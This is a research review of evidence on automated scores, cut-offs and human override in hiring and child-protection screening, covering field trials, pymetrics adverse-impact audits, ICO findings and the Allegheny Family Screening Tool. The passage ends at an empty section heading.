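On tasks with a right answer, people often give AI too little weight. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two AI models. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was more accurate alone than with a human partner.

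A recruiter may read the same CV that the algorithm used to calculate its score. If the recruiter treats the score as an independent second opinion, they count the same evidence twice. Kong and colleagues show that when people do this, a more capable AI can make their decisions less accurate, and that giving its advice less weight can partly offset the mistake.

### From paid participants to working reviewers

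Professional experience may change the type of mistake reviewers make. The fact-checking participants mainly overrated their own information. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues, professional radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight but did not overrate their own. Either mistake can make it worthwhile to automate cases where the AI is confident, but training reviewers to doubt themselves would suit the fact-checking participants better than the radiologists.

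The Joint Research Centre's experiment is the best guide to how working recruiters might respond to biased advice, because its participants had relevant jobs. But they were paid a few euros to choose between strangers described by six facts, and had no manager to answer to. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, interviewees said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Reviewers in real workplaces could therefore be more or less willing to challenge a score, depending on what their employer rewards.

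Reviewers at work may also have information that the algorithm lacks. A fraud analyst can phone a customer, and a recruiter can ask an applicant about a gap in a CV. This extra information could make human review more valuable than it was in the fact-checking task, where the newer AI could also search the web. A recruiter with only a few minutes per application and no contact with the applicant has less of an advantage.

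For these reasons, an organisation should not copy the thresholds of 0.33 and 0.69. It could use the same method to measure V(x) for its own reviewers, but only if it can find out the right answers. An insurer could investigate a random sample of claims to find out which were fraudulent, but an employer usually cannot tell how often its recruiters were wrong to reject someone, because of the selective labels problem.

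## Field experiments in hiring and child protection

Few organisations have let researchers randomise how they handle real applicants or families. Of the trials that exist, one applied a cut-off to only some people, and the rest changed what staff could see about a person or how the organisation collected that information.

### Automatic interviews for high scorers

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes the closest thing to a test of automatic acceptance, a résumé-screening experiment at a large multinational company. The company was hiring software engineers, and human screeners normally decided whom to interview. Over roughly a year, an algorithm scored about 40,000 applications by estimating each applicant's chance of getting a job offer. About 800 applicants (2%) scored at or above the cut-off of 10%. Half of them, picked at random, got an interview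 automatically. Human screeners reviewed the other half and everyone below the cut-off. The interviewers did not know how any applicant had been selected.

Screeners interviewed about 50% of the high scorers they handled. Automatic acceptance raised the share interviewed to about 80%, and the remaining 20% withdrew, usually because they had taken another job. The extra 30% are applicants whom the screeners would have turned down, most often for a lack of qualifications. This group's pass rate, calculated by dividing the extra passes by the extra interviews, was 37%. With 400 applicants in each half, there were about 120 extra interviews and 44 extra job offers. Applicants accepted about 87% of these offers.

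Cowgill reports that applicants chosen only by the algorithm were 14% more likely to pass the interview than those chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. Once hired, they also added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude measure of a programmer's work, although colleagues reviewed each contribution. The paper is an unfinished draft that leaves some of the comparison figures blank, so the direction of these results is more certain than their exact size.

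The gains came mainly from non-traditional candidates, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and people with no referral or previous job. The algorithm also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. This is surprising because its training data counted people as failures if the screeners had never interviewed them, which is one way an algorithm learns human bias in Rambachan and Roth's model.

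Cowgill explains the result by the screeners' inconsistency. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The stronger type of candidate passes 60% of interviews and the weaker type 30%, but the recruiter is biased towards the weaker type. The algorithm sees only how often each type ended up with an offer:

| How often the recruiter picks the stronger type | Offers recorded for the stronger type | Offers recorded for the weaker type | Type the algorithm then picks |
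|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | 22.5% | Weaker, every time |
| 40% | 24% | 18% | Stronger, every time |

If the recruiter goes against the bias often enough, the algorithm can learn from the records which type is stronger and correct the mistake. Otherwise, the algorithm makes things worse by cutting the stronger type's chance of an interview from 25% to zero. In the experiment, automatic acceptance helped non-traditional candidates at a company whose screeners had let enough of them through in the past, so the result doesn't show that it helps them generally.

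The same training data also make the cut-off harder to interpret. The score estimated the chance that the company would interview an applicant and make an offer, so it understated the ability of the kinds of people whom screeners usually rejected. The algorithm could still help these applicants by penalising them less than the screeners did. Cowgill warns that someone who inspected only the algorithm's weights could see a penalty for inexperience and wrongly conclude that the system harmed inexperienced applicants.

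Screeners also evaluated applicants who had automatically been given an interview, knowing that the algorithm had recommended them. They agreed with the recommendation for 85% of those who had not withdrawn, compared with 60% when they judged high scorers without knowing about the algorithm. Agreeing was easy because the interview would go ahead anyway. Adding the screeners' ratings to the algorithm's ranking did not improve predictions of who would pass.

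The company made an offer to anyone who passed, so an automatic interview for one applicant did not take a place from another. The results may not carry over to an employer with limited interview slots, which would have to drop someone for each applicant it accepted automatically. The effect on fairness would then depend on whom it dropped.

### A risk score for child protection teams

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) tested showing an automated score to people who still made the decision themselves. The trial took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. The teams sent an investigator in about 30% of cases.

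For some families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimated the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%. The screen showed the highest score in the household most prominently. The algorithm used the family's past records but not the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. It also left out race, ethnicity and disability.

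The trial randomised by household whether workers could see the score, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. It covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Workers wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the agency did not produce. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, into one index. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, a result just within the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. Hospital admissions for injury alone fell by 21%, from 0.17 per child to 0.13, a result slightly outside that limit. The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%, though Grimon and Mills had not registered that comparison in advance.

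When workers had access to the score, they chose differently among children with similar scores, but the number of investigations did not change and they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The children they did not investigate went on to suffer less harm, and the share of investigations that uncovered an injury rose from about 6% to 11%. The teams also wrote more often in their notes about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation.

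The social workers knew something important that the algorithm did not, while the screeners in the résumé experiment read the same résumés as the algorithm. This difference may explain why human judgement was useful in child protection but added nothing to the algorithm's ranking of résumés.

The effect on racial gaps is large but very uncertain. Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children at a similar level of risk. With the score, their rate was close to that of other children. The trial included only 170 Black children, however, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all risk levels, the score lowered the investigation rate for Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, though this estimate is also imprecise. Grimon and Mills did not detect more harm among the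 low-scoring Black children whom workers no longer investigated, but with so few children they could easily have missed it.

The trial could not include a group of families for whom the score alone decided whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as a clear report of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the child's score is low. It also rules out an investigation if the allegation would not amount to abuse or neglect, even if the score is high.

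Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They had to guess how much an investigation would have helped children whom workers had not investigated. They also assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children whom only the workers chose to investigate would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, estimated harm was no lower than when workers could see the score and made the decision themselves. If the agency had followed the scores alone, it would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did.

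A milder alternative is to make investigation mandatory above a high score, as Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has done. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers had no score, but only 0.1 above when they had one. A mandatory threshold would therefore correct fewer mistakes when workers have the score, because they already catch many of the children the rule is meant to protect.

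### Interviews by AI

In newer hiring trials, AI collects information that a résumé lacks. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with the platform. Applicants for technical jobs answered an AI interviewer's questions for 30 to 40 minutes. The system then rated each skill and wrote a report for the recruiter.

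In the first experiment, all 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, and the random assignment determined whether their recruiter saw the report. This tested the information shown to a human. The second experiment randomised 34,493 applicants for one junior post between an ordinary process and one that began with the AI interview. It therefore tested a new source of information together with its effect on who stayed in the running. In both, a hiring manager who did not know about the assignment interviewed the finalists:

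| Experiment | Finalists | Passed, chosen without AI report | Passed, chosen with AI report | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report shown or hidden | 140 | 29% | 46% | 17.5 points (8.5) |
| Whole process with or without AI interview | 70 | 34% | 54% | 20.0 points (11.8) |

These figures count finalists as failures if they did not turn up. The second difference is 19 passes out of 35 instead of 12, which could plausibly be due to chance. The group with AI interviews also had almost three times as many applicants for the same 35 places. In one of Aka and colleagues' simulations, the larger pool alone raised the pass rate by 4.5 percentage points.

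The reports seem to have helped by giving recruiters a check on applicants' résumés. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no sign of it in the interview. An independent programmer who reviewed 60 interviews agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had a skill. Recruiters who saw the reports chose finalists with weaker résumé scores but stronger demonstrated skills.

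The second experiment also produced something close to an automatic rejection, although nobody had designed one. The platform gave a "pass" label to candidates who met fixed standards for skills, experience and proctoring, but recruiters could shortlist anyone. Only 25% of the 25,536 people invited to the AI interview completed it, and only 287 earned the label. In practice, recruiters didn't consider the 19,133 who had not completed the interview, so three quarters of the applicants had no real chance of being chosen, even though recruiters formally made every choice.

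Applicants who dropped out were not clearly worse candidates. Their résumé scores were only 1.4 points lower on average, and everything Aka and colleagues knew about them explained less than 1% of the variation in who completed the interview. Men were slightly more likely to finish than women.

*A Brave New World of Hiring*, another field experiment, compared AI-assessed recorded interviews with live interviews and with no interview, for about 3,000 applicants to US technology jobs. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, the recorded interview reduced the share of applicants who continued their application by about 53%, and it deterred women and the best-qualified applicants most. However, the AI's assessments predicted applicants' later success in finding work better than human recruiters' did.

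An earlier field experiment by Avery and co-authors found that using AI narrowed the gender gap in completed applications, partly because women expected less bias from an AI than from a human assessor. The two results are compatible if an extra interview deters women but a human assessor deters them more. Avery and co-authors also found that human evaluators rated women lower than men, and that showing the evaluators the AI scores closed this gap.

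### When only the interviewer changes

The largest of the hiring trials varied the source of the recruiters' information, but not the cut-off or the decision-maker. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. After an initial screening, the recruitment firm randomly assigned them to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), the experiment randomised 67,056 applicants, of whom 53,660 were in the direct comparison between AI and human interviewers.

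Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those a human interviewed, a 12% increase. The share who were hired and stayed at least a month rose by 17%, so recruiters do not seem to have made the extra offers by lowering their standards. Jabarian and Henkel's 2026 revision also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. The firm's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse.

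The AI covered more of the required topics, and recruiters gave fewer low scores to the interviews it conducted. Compared with their own interviews, recruiters relied less on the AI interview scores and more on the language test. In a survey of applicants, reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% with human interviewers to 3.30% with AI. However, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and technical problems affected 7%. The partner firm had no role in the analysis, but Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

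These results provide little evidence about automated decisions, because applicants in this trial spoke with a machine but a human made the decision. An applicant below a rejection threshold may instead speak with a human and be rejected by a machine.

### Why trials rarely randomise automatic rejection

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to be rejected on a score alone. Giving some people an extra chance is easier to justify than taking one away. In the résumé experiment, random assignment could only add an interview. The statistical method also depended on this, since it assumes that assignment never makes anyone less likely to get an interview.

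An employer could test automatic rejection by applying it to half of its low scorers and having recruiters read the other half's applications. The difference in hires would show how many good employees the threshold had excluded. But during the trial the employer would lose those employees, and the applicants would lose jobs. The trial would also not identify capable people whom both recruiters and the algorithm overlook. To find them, the employer would have to interview low scorers at random. If 2% of them could pass, it would need about 50 interviews to find each one. The company in the résumé experiment set its cut-off at 10% partly because it could conduct only a limited number of extra interviews.

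In that experiment, the 800 or so applicants above the cut-off accounted for about 30% of the company's hires from the pool. The other 70% scored below it and were hired only because human screeners had read their applications. If the company had used the same cut-off for automatic rejection, it would have lost all of these hires. With a lower rejection threshold, it would have lost only those who scored below that threshold.

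## Hiring records: who is rejected before a human looks

Outside trials, employers routinely reject applicants based on scores, and their records can show whom a cut-off excludes. The largest set of records comes from pymetrics, a company that builds hiring algorithms for employers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained its scores for 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask them to remove confidential information but could not veto the findings.

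### What the score measured

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game records of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The score, from 0 to 1, therefore reflects how much an applicant plays like people who already have the job. The employer influences the score mainly by choosing which employees to include in the training data.

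With a cut-off of 0.5, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applicants at the average position. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so the cut-off typically left roughly 1,000 people below it.

### Why the totals pass and single positions fail

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The Black rate is 90% of the white rate, above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported pooled data that also met this threshold.

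But people apply to particular jobs, and the US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. A small invented example shows how pooling can hide a problem:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Position 2 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both together | 240 of 400 (60%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 0.92 |

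The combined ratio of 0.92 raises no concern, yet a quarter of the Black applicants applied to a position that clearly fails.

Pooling positions can also create a gap that exists at no single position. Suppose 80% of applicants are recommended at one position and 40% at another, regardless of race. If 300 of 400 white applicants apply to the first and 300 of 400 Black applicants apply to the second, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71.

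Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. To count as adverse impact, a gap had to fail the four-fifths rule and be statistically significant. They tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race:

| Group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them | Extra recommendations if rates had been equal |
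|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

The 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions tested, not of all 1,746, and it includes a correction for the false alarms that hundreds of tests produce. Without the correction, 136 positions (17.6%) fail for Black applicants. An agency investigating one employer might reasonably use the uncorrected result, since it would not be testing hundreds of positions.

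The share of Black applicants' applications that go to positions failing the test is more than twice the share of positions that fail it. This may be partly because a gap of a given size is easier to confirm at a position with many applicants. Some positions with few applicants may have equally large gaps that the test cannot detect.

Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by type of work, occurring in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Few positions had adverse impact by gender alone, but 43.84% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. That figure is high partly because combining race and gender creates more groups, such as white men and Hispanic women, and Black women are compared with whichever group has the highest selection rate.

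These gaps arose even though the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tries to remove group differences from each model before clients use it. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed the models, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well. They recommend that auditors test each position separately, whereas New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to allow pooling data across employers.

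### Rejected by every employer

A shared vendor can also affect individuals, regardless of their group. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for people the algorithms reject for every position they apply to. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some applicants would be rejected from every position they applied to even if the decisions were unrelated. If ten positions each had a 50% rejection rate and the decisions were independent, one in 1,024 people who applied to all ten would be rejected from all of them. To calculate the rate expected by chance, Bommasani and colleagues multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person applied to, then averaged the results. The observed rate was higher than this for every number of applications.

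One explanation is that the models used the same evidence. pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, and 12 of the games were common to every position. Playing badly on one day could therefore affect a person's applications for almost a year. Also, 42 models were used for positions at more than one company. An applicant scored twice by the same model got the same score both times, although few people in the data were scored by the same model at different employers.

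Models may also agree in rejecting an applicant because the applicant is weaker. Suppose half of all applicants have a 70% chance of rejection at each position and the other half have a 30% chance. Each position rejects 50% of applicants, but 1.4% of people are rejected by all ten, about 14 times as many as if everyone had a 50% chance. Ten recruiters working separately would produce the same pattern if the first half were weaker candidates. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how much of the excess came from shared errors.

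For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by Kline and co-authors, who sent about 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large US companies. Rejection by every company was about as common in that experiment as chance predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess of such rejections in the pymetrics data may therefore be a feature of screening by a single vendor. However, Kline and co-authors designed their résumés to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Employers had little reason to agree about which invented applicants were better, since these did not differ as real applicants do.

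Applying to more positions would reduce systemic rejection, but slowly. pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models and produced results for 939 applicants. None was rejected by every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations got 52. In a more realistic simulation, people applied only to positions that had attracted some of the same applicants as their real choices. They needed about 25 applications to bring the rate of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

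The figure of 25 is approximate because it depends on the few applicants whom most models rejected, and 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. The 4% figure is also based on a small group, about 21 of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions. The 10% figure for four applications represents about 3,600 people. Most applicants (84%) made one application through pymetrics, and the data do not show where else they applied.

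### What happened to people below the cut-off

The pymetrics records include recommendations but not employers' final decisions. Bommasani and colleagues treat "not recommended" as a rejection because employers could hardly read thousands of applications per position, but clients used the scores in different ways. The paper cites research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted candidates from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. If some pymetrics clients did the same, counting every "not recommended" as a rejection overstates how many people a cut-off alone excluded.

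Race is also missing for about 60% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect to undercount adverse impact as a result, since positions with too few answers drop out of the analysis. People who state their race may differ from those who don't. The records end in 2022 and cover one game-based test, so the findings may not apply to software that reads résumés.

More recently, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Most said their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected candidates. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases nobody intervened. It concluded that many employers using these tools were probably making some decisions without meaningful human involvement.

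The employers volunteered and this was not an audit, so the finding does not measure how common the practice is. The problem could be worse elsewhere if employers with something to hide were less likely to volunteer. The regulator also did not examine whether the practice had harmed anyone.

According to the ICO, many vendors did not design or market their scores for making decisions. A vendor can therefore accurately describe its tool as decision support while a client uses it to reject everyone with a low score. Each company can believe that the other provides the human judgement.

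The regulator had earlier audited the vendors. ICO (2024) reports that they accepted all of its nearly 300 recommendations, at least in part. According to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*, the audits ran from August 2023 to May 2024 and found, among other problems, a lack of accuracy testing. An employer that relies on a tool without such testing to reject people may have no good estimate of how often the tool is wrong.

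### Knockout questions and scored cut-offs

Some automatic rejections involve no score. The ICO's *Key findings* describes yes-or-no "kill questions" (or "knockout questions") that employers ask at the start of an application, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK or a qualification the job requires. A wrong answer ends the application, however strong the rest of it is.

The regulator does not consider this result a decision, because the software applies a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate. The applicant can also usually work out which answer caused the rejection and whether it was correct. A score, by contrast, combines many facts, so a strength can make up for a weakness, but an applicant who falls just short may never learn why.

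A fixed rule can be a poor guide to who can do the job. Fuller, Raman and colleagues, in *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report from Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture, found that 48% of employers filtered candidates for middle-skills jobs by employment gaps of more than six months. Employers believed that people with more recent experience were likely to have better skills. The filter rejects people who left work because of a difficult pregnancy, a spouse's illness or a military family's relocation, along with people whose skills have faded. An employer could still hire someone with a gap, unlike someone without a required work permit.

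### How common automatic rejection is

*Hidden Workers* is also the source of the widely repeated statistic that over 90% of employers use software to filter or rank applicants. Its survey covered more than 2,250 executives in the US, the UK and Germany in early 2020. Only 63% of employers had a recruitment management system (75% in the US), so the 90% must refer to employers that had one. Bommasani and colleagues cite the report as showing that over 90% of all US employers use algorithms to screen or rank, which is too high. The statistic also includes ranking, so it doesn't measure how many employers use software to reject applicants.

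Fuller and colleagues report that 88% of the executives believed their process excluded qualified candidates for high-skills jobs because the candidates did not match the exact criteria in the job description. For middle-skills jobs, the figure was 94%.

Newer surveys have widely differing results on automatic rejection. The results below come from CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, The Global Recruiter's *AI used by 73 per cent of Recruiters*, MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* and HR Tech Feed's *Survey*.

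| Reported by | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CPA Practice Advisor | US hiring managers | 6% say AI can advance or reject people with limited human review |
| The Global Recruiter | 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals | 37% automate rejections entirely |
| MyPerfectResume | US employers | 65% say AI rejects candidates before any human review |
| HR Tech Feed | Nearly 1,400 workers at US companies | About 75% of companies let AI reject candidates without human review |

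Much of the disagreement probably comes from the wording. In the survey with the 6% result, another 19% of managers said AI screens out some candidates using rules set by humans. Those rules could include knockout questions, which a respondent to a different survey might count as AI rejecting people before human review.

The highest figure, three in four, depends on how one reads the survey answers. HR Dive, describing what appears to be the same survey, reports that 35% of companies using AI reject candidates "based on AI recommendations" at any stage and another 39% do so only at the initial stages, which together make up the three in four. A recruiter who reads a recommendation, checks the CV and then rejects the candidate would fit HR Dive's description but not HR Tech Feed's.

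The share of employers that use automatic rejection is also a poor measure of the share of applicants it rejects. In the MyPerfectResume survey, 26% of employers said AI rejects at most a quarter of applicants, and 3% said more than three quarters. Companies that sell résumé services or background checks conducted these surveys, and none of them checked the answers against hiring records. The surveys make it unlikely that automatic rejection is rare, but they do not reliably measure how common it is.

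### Managers who overruled a test

Recruiters who read low-scoring applications improve hiring only if they can recognise when the score is wrong. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied this at 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The companies encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred.

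Staff turnover was a serious problem for these companies. The median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. After the companies introduced the test, new hires stayed just over 25% longer than comparable hires made without it.

Hoffman and colleagues looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers to see what happened when managers went against the ratings. For each hire, they counted every higher-rated applicant who went unhired as an exception, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that applicant pool. For example, a manager who hires one green and one yellow applicant from a pool of six greens and four yellows makes five exceptions, because five greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring two yellows would have produced 12, so the exception rate is 5/12, or 42%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

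Among managers at the same location with similar applicant pools, those whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed in the job for about 6% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

To check whether some managers simply had weaker green applicants to choose from, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Passed-over greens also stayed 4% longer than yellows hired first, but that difference could be due to chance. At the six companies that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not seem to hire more productive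 people.

The records do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have ignored the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. However, the result still comes from comparing managers who chose differently, not from an experiment.

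Even taken at face value, the result is not a strong reason to reject every red applicant automatically. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, yellows had stayed only 18 days longer on average than reds, and greens 12 days longer than yellows. The gaps might be wider among all applicants, since managers may have hired only the reds who impressed them. Some managers may also have made good exceptions that don't show up in the averages. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that companies could limit the number of exceptions, especially for managers who make many, or give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out.

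The researchers also caution that managers' judgement may be worth more in skilled or complex jobs. The managers in the study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover their hiring mistakes.

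## Child welfare records: a threshold that staff may override

The Department of Human Services (DHS) in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016, hotline staff have used a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports to investigate. If the score is high enough, the default is to investigate, and staff need a supervisor's approval to override that default.

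State law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. The tool affects only the remaining reports, which mostly allege neglect. These made up 79% of all reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### How the thresholds work

The first version of the tool used two models. One estimated the chance that a child would be removed from home within two years if the county investigated. The other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. The software turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, with each number covering 5% of the children in past reports. Staff saw the household's highest score for any child on either model, but only the removal score counted towards the threshold. If any child's removal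 score was 18 or more, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in".

Allegheny County DHS's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) says the county designed the threshold to capture as many children as possible who are at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. This aim addresses only the mistake of missing such children, whereas a calculation of total harm would also count unnecessary investigations of families.

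In November 2018 the county dropped the second model, partly because repeated reports can come from custody disputes and because Black children are overrepresented in reports. It also added a default for low scores. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, set out the new rules:

| Category | Condition | Default | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Highest score above 17 and a child aged 16 or younger | Investigate, unless a supervisor overrides with a written reason | 24% |
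| Low risk | Highest score below 11 and every child at least 12 | Do not investigate | 4% |
| Other | Everything else | None; staff decide with the score in view | 72% |

In the high-risk and low-risk categories, the screen shows the name of the rule instead of the score. The low-risk default is weaker because staff can investigate without a supervisor's approval (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*). The paper also reports that in October 2019 the county widened the low-risk rule to cover scores up to 12 in households with no child aged six or younger.

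Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children, but the high-risk rule covers 24% of reports, because one child with a high score is enough to trigger it. If a household had two children with unrelated scores, there would be a 28% chance that at least one of them scored 18 or more. Siblings share much of their family history, so the real effect is smaller, but larger families still have more chances to cross the threshold.

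Allegheny County DHS still uses the tool. Its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". But the model predicts whether a court will remove the child, which also depends on what officials notice and decide. To check whether the score also reflects harm, Vaithianathan and colleagues compared it with hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for injury were 1.73 times as high for children in high-risk cases as for others. The ratio was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children, so the high-risk label was less informative about Black children's risk of injury.

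### How often staff follow the default

The county published two years of results for the first version, from December 2016 to November 2018:

| Score category | Share investigated | Share of investigated cases accepted for services | Accepted after investigation, per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% | 27 |
| High | 47% | 41% | 19 |
| Medium | 42% | 37% | 16 |
| Low | 31% | 35% | 11 |
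| No score | 23% | 29% | 7 |

Staff dismissed 39% of the cases labelled "mandatory". According to Allegheny County DHS, many of these cases involved older children whose families had a long history with the agency, but staff did not consider the new allegations to be abuse or neglect. The county noted that hospital data showed a raised risk of serious injury, including self-harm, among such children. It considered offering them support outside the child protection system and adopting a stronger rule for very high and very low scores.

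Staff investigated 31% of low-scoring cases, and the county accepted 35% of the investigated cases for services, or about 11 of every 100 low-scoring cases. Investigators did not see the score, so it could not have influenced their findings directly. If the county had automatically dismissed every low-scoring case, it would have missed the families it accepted for services, although some of them may not have wanted its involvement.

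A default also depends on staff running the score in time. In late 2017, when call volumes rose and several staff were absent, the hotline began sorting reports into piles by how serious they sounded. When staff ran the scores, sometimes a week or two later, some cases in the "likely not serious" pile had high ones. The county had no monitoring to catch this and found the problem by luck.

More recent evidence also suggests that staff pay most attention to very high and very low scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of child welfare workers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores. When workers disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed their decisions to match the score.

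### When the screen showed the wrong score

A software fault in the first version made it possible to test whether staff could recognise a wrong score. The tool sometimes failed to retrieve parts of a family's record and counted them as zero. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with scores recalculated later from corrected data. It covered 11,802 reports on which staff had a choice. Most of the wrong scores were close to the recalculated ones, but some put a case on the wrong side of the mandatory threshold.

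Staff took the tool into account to some extent. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose recalculated score fell in the mandatory range, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory. They were more sceptical when the label was a mistake, but still investigated 57% of those cases.

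Staff did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the county accepted more than half of the underrated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. For cases that belonged in the mandatory range, staff were no less likely to investigate when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

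Outside the top range, however, staff showed no clear tendency to discount scores that were too high. They were better at spotting danger the tool had missed than at preventing investigations based on inflated scores.

Hindsight may explain part of this result. Some scores changed because information about a family, such as the alleged perpetrator's identity, changed after the report. An investigation could produce such information, which would make the original score look too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the software fault did.

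Staff could still look up the correct records, and they had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people hired later would do as well. If the threshold had been fully automatic, nobody could have caught these mistakes before they affected a family.

The study found little change in fairness. Investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. In the mandatory range, rates rose for both groups, and slightly more for white children. They did not vary with the poverty rate of the family's neighbourhood.

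### If the score had decided alone
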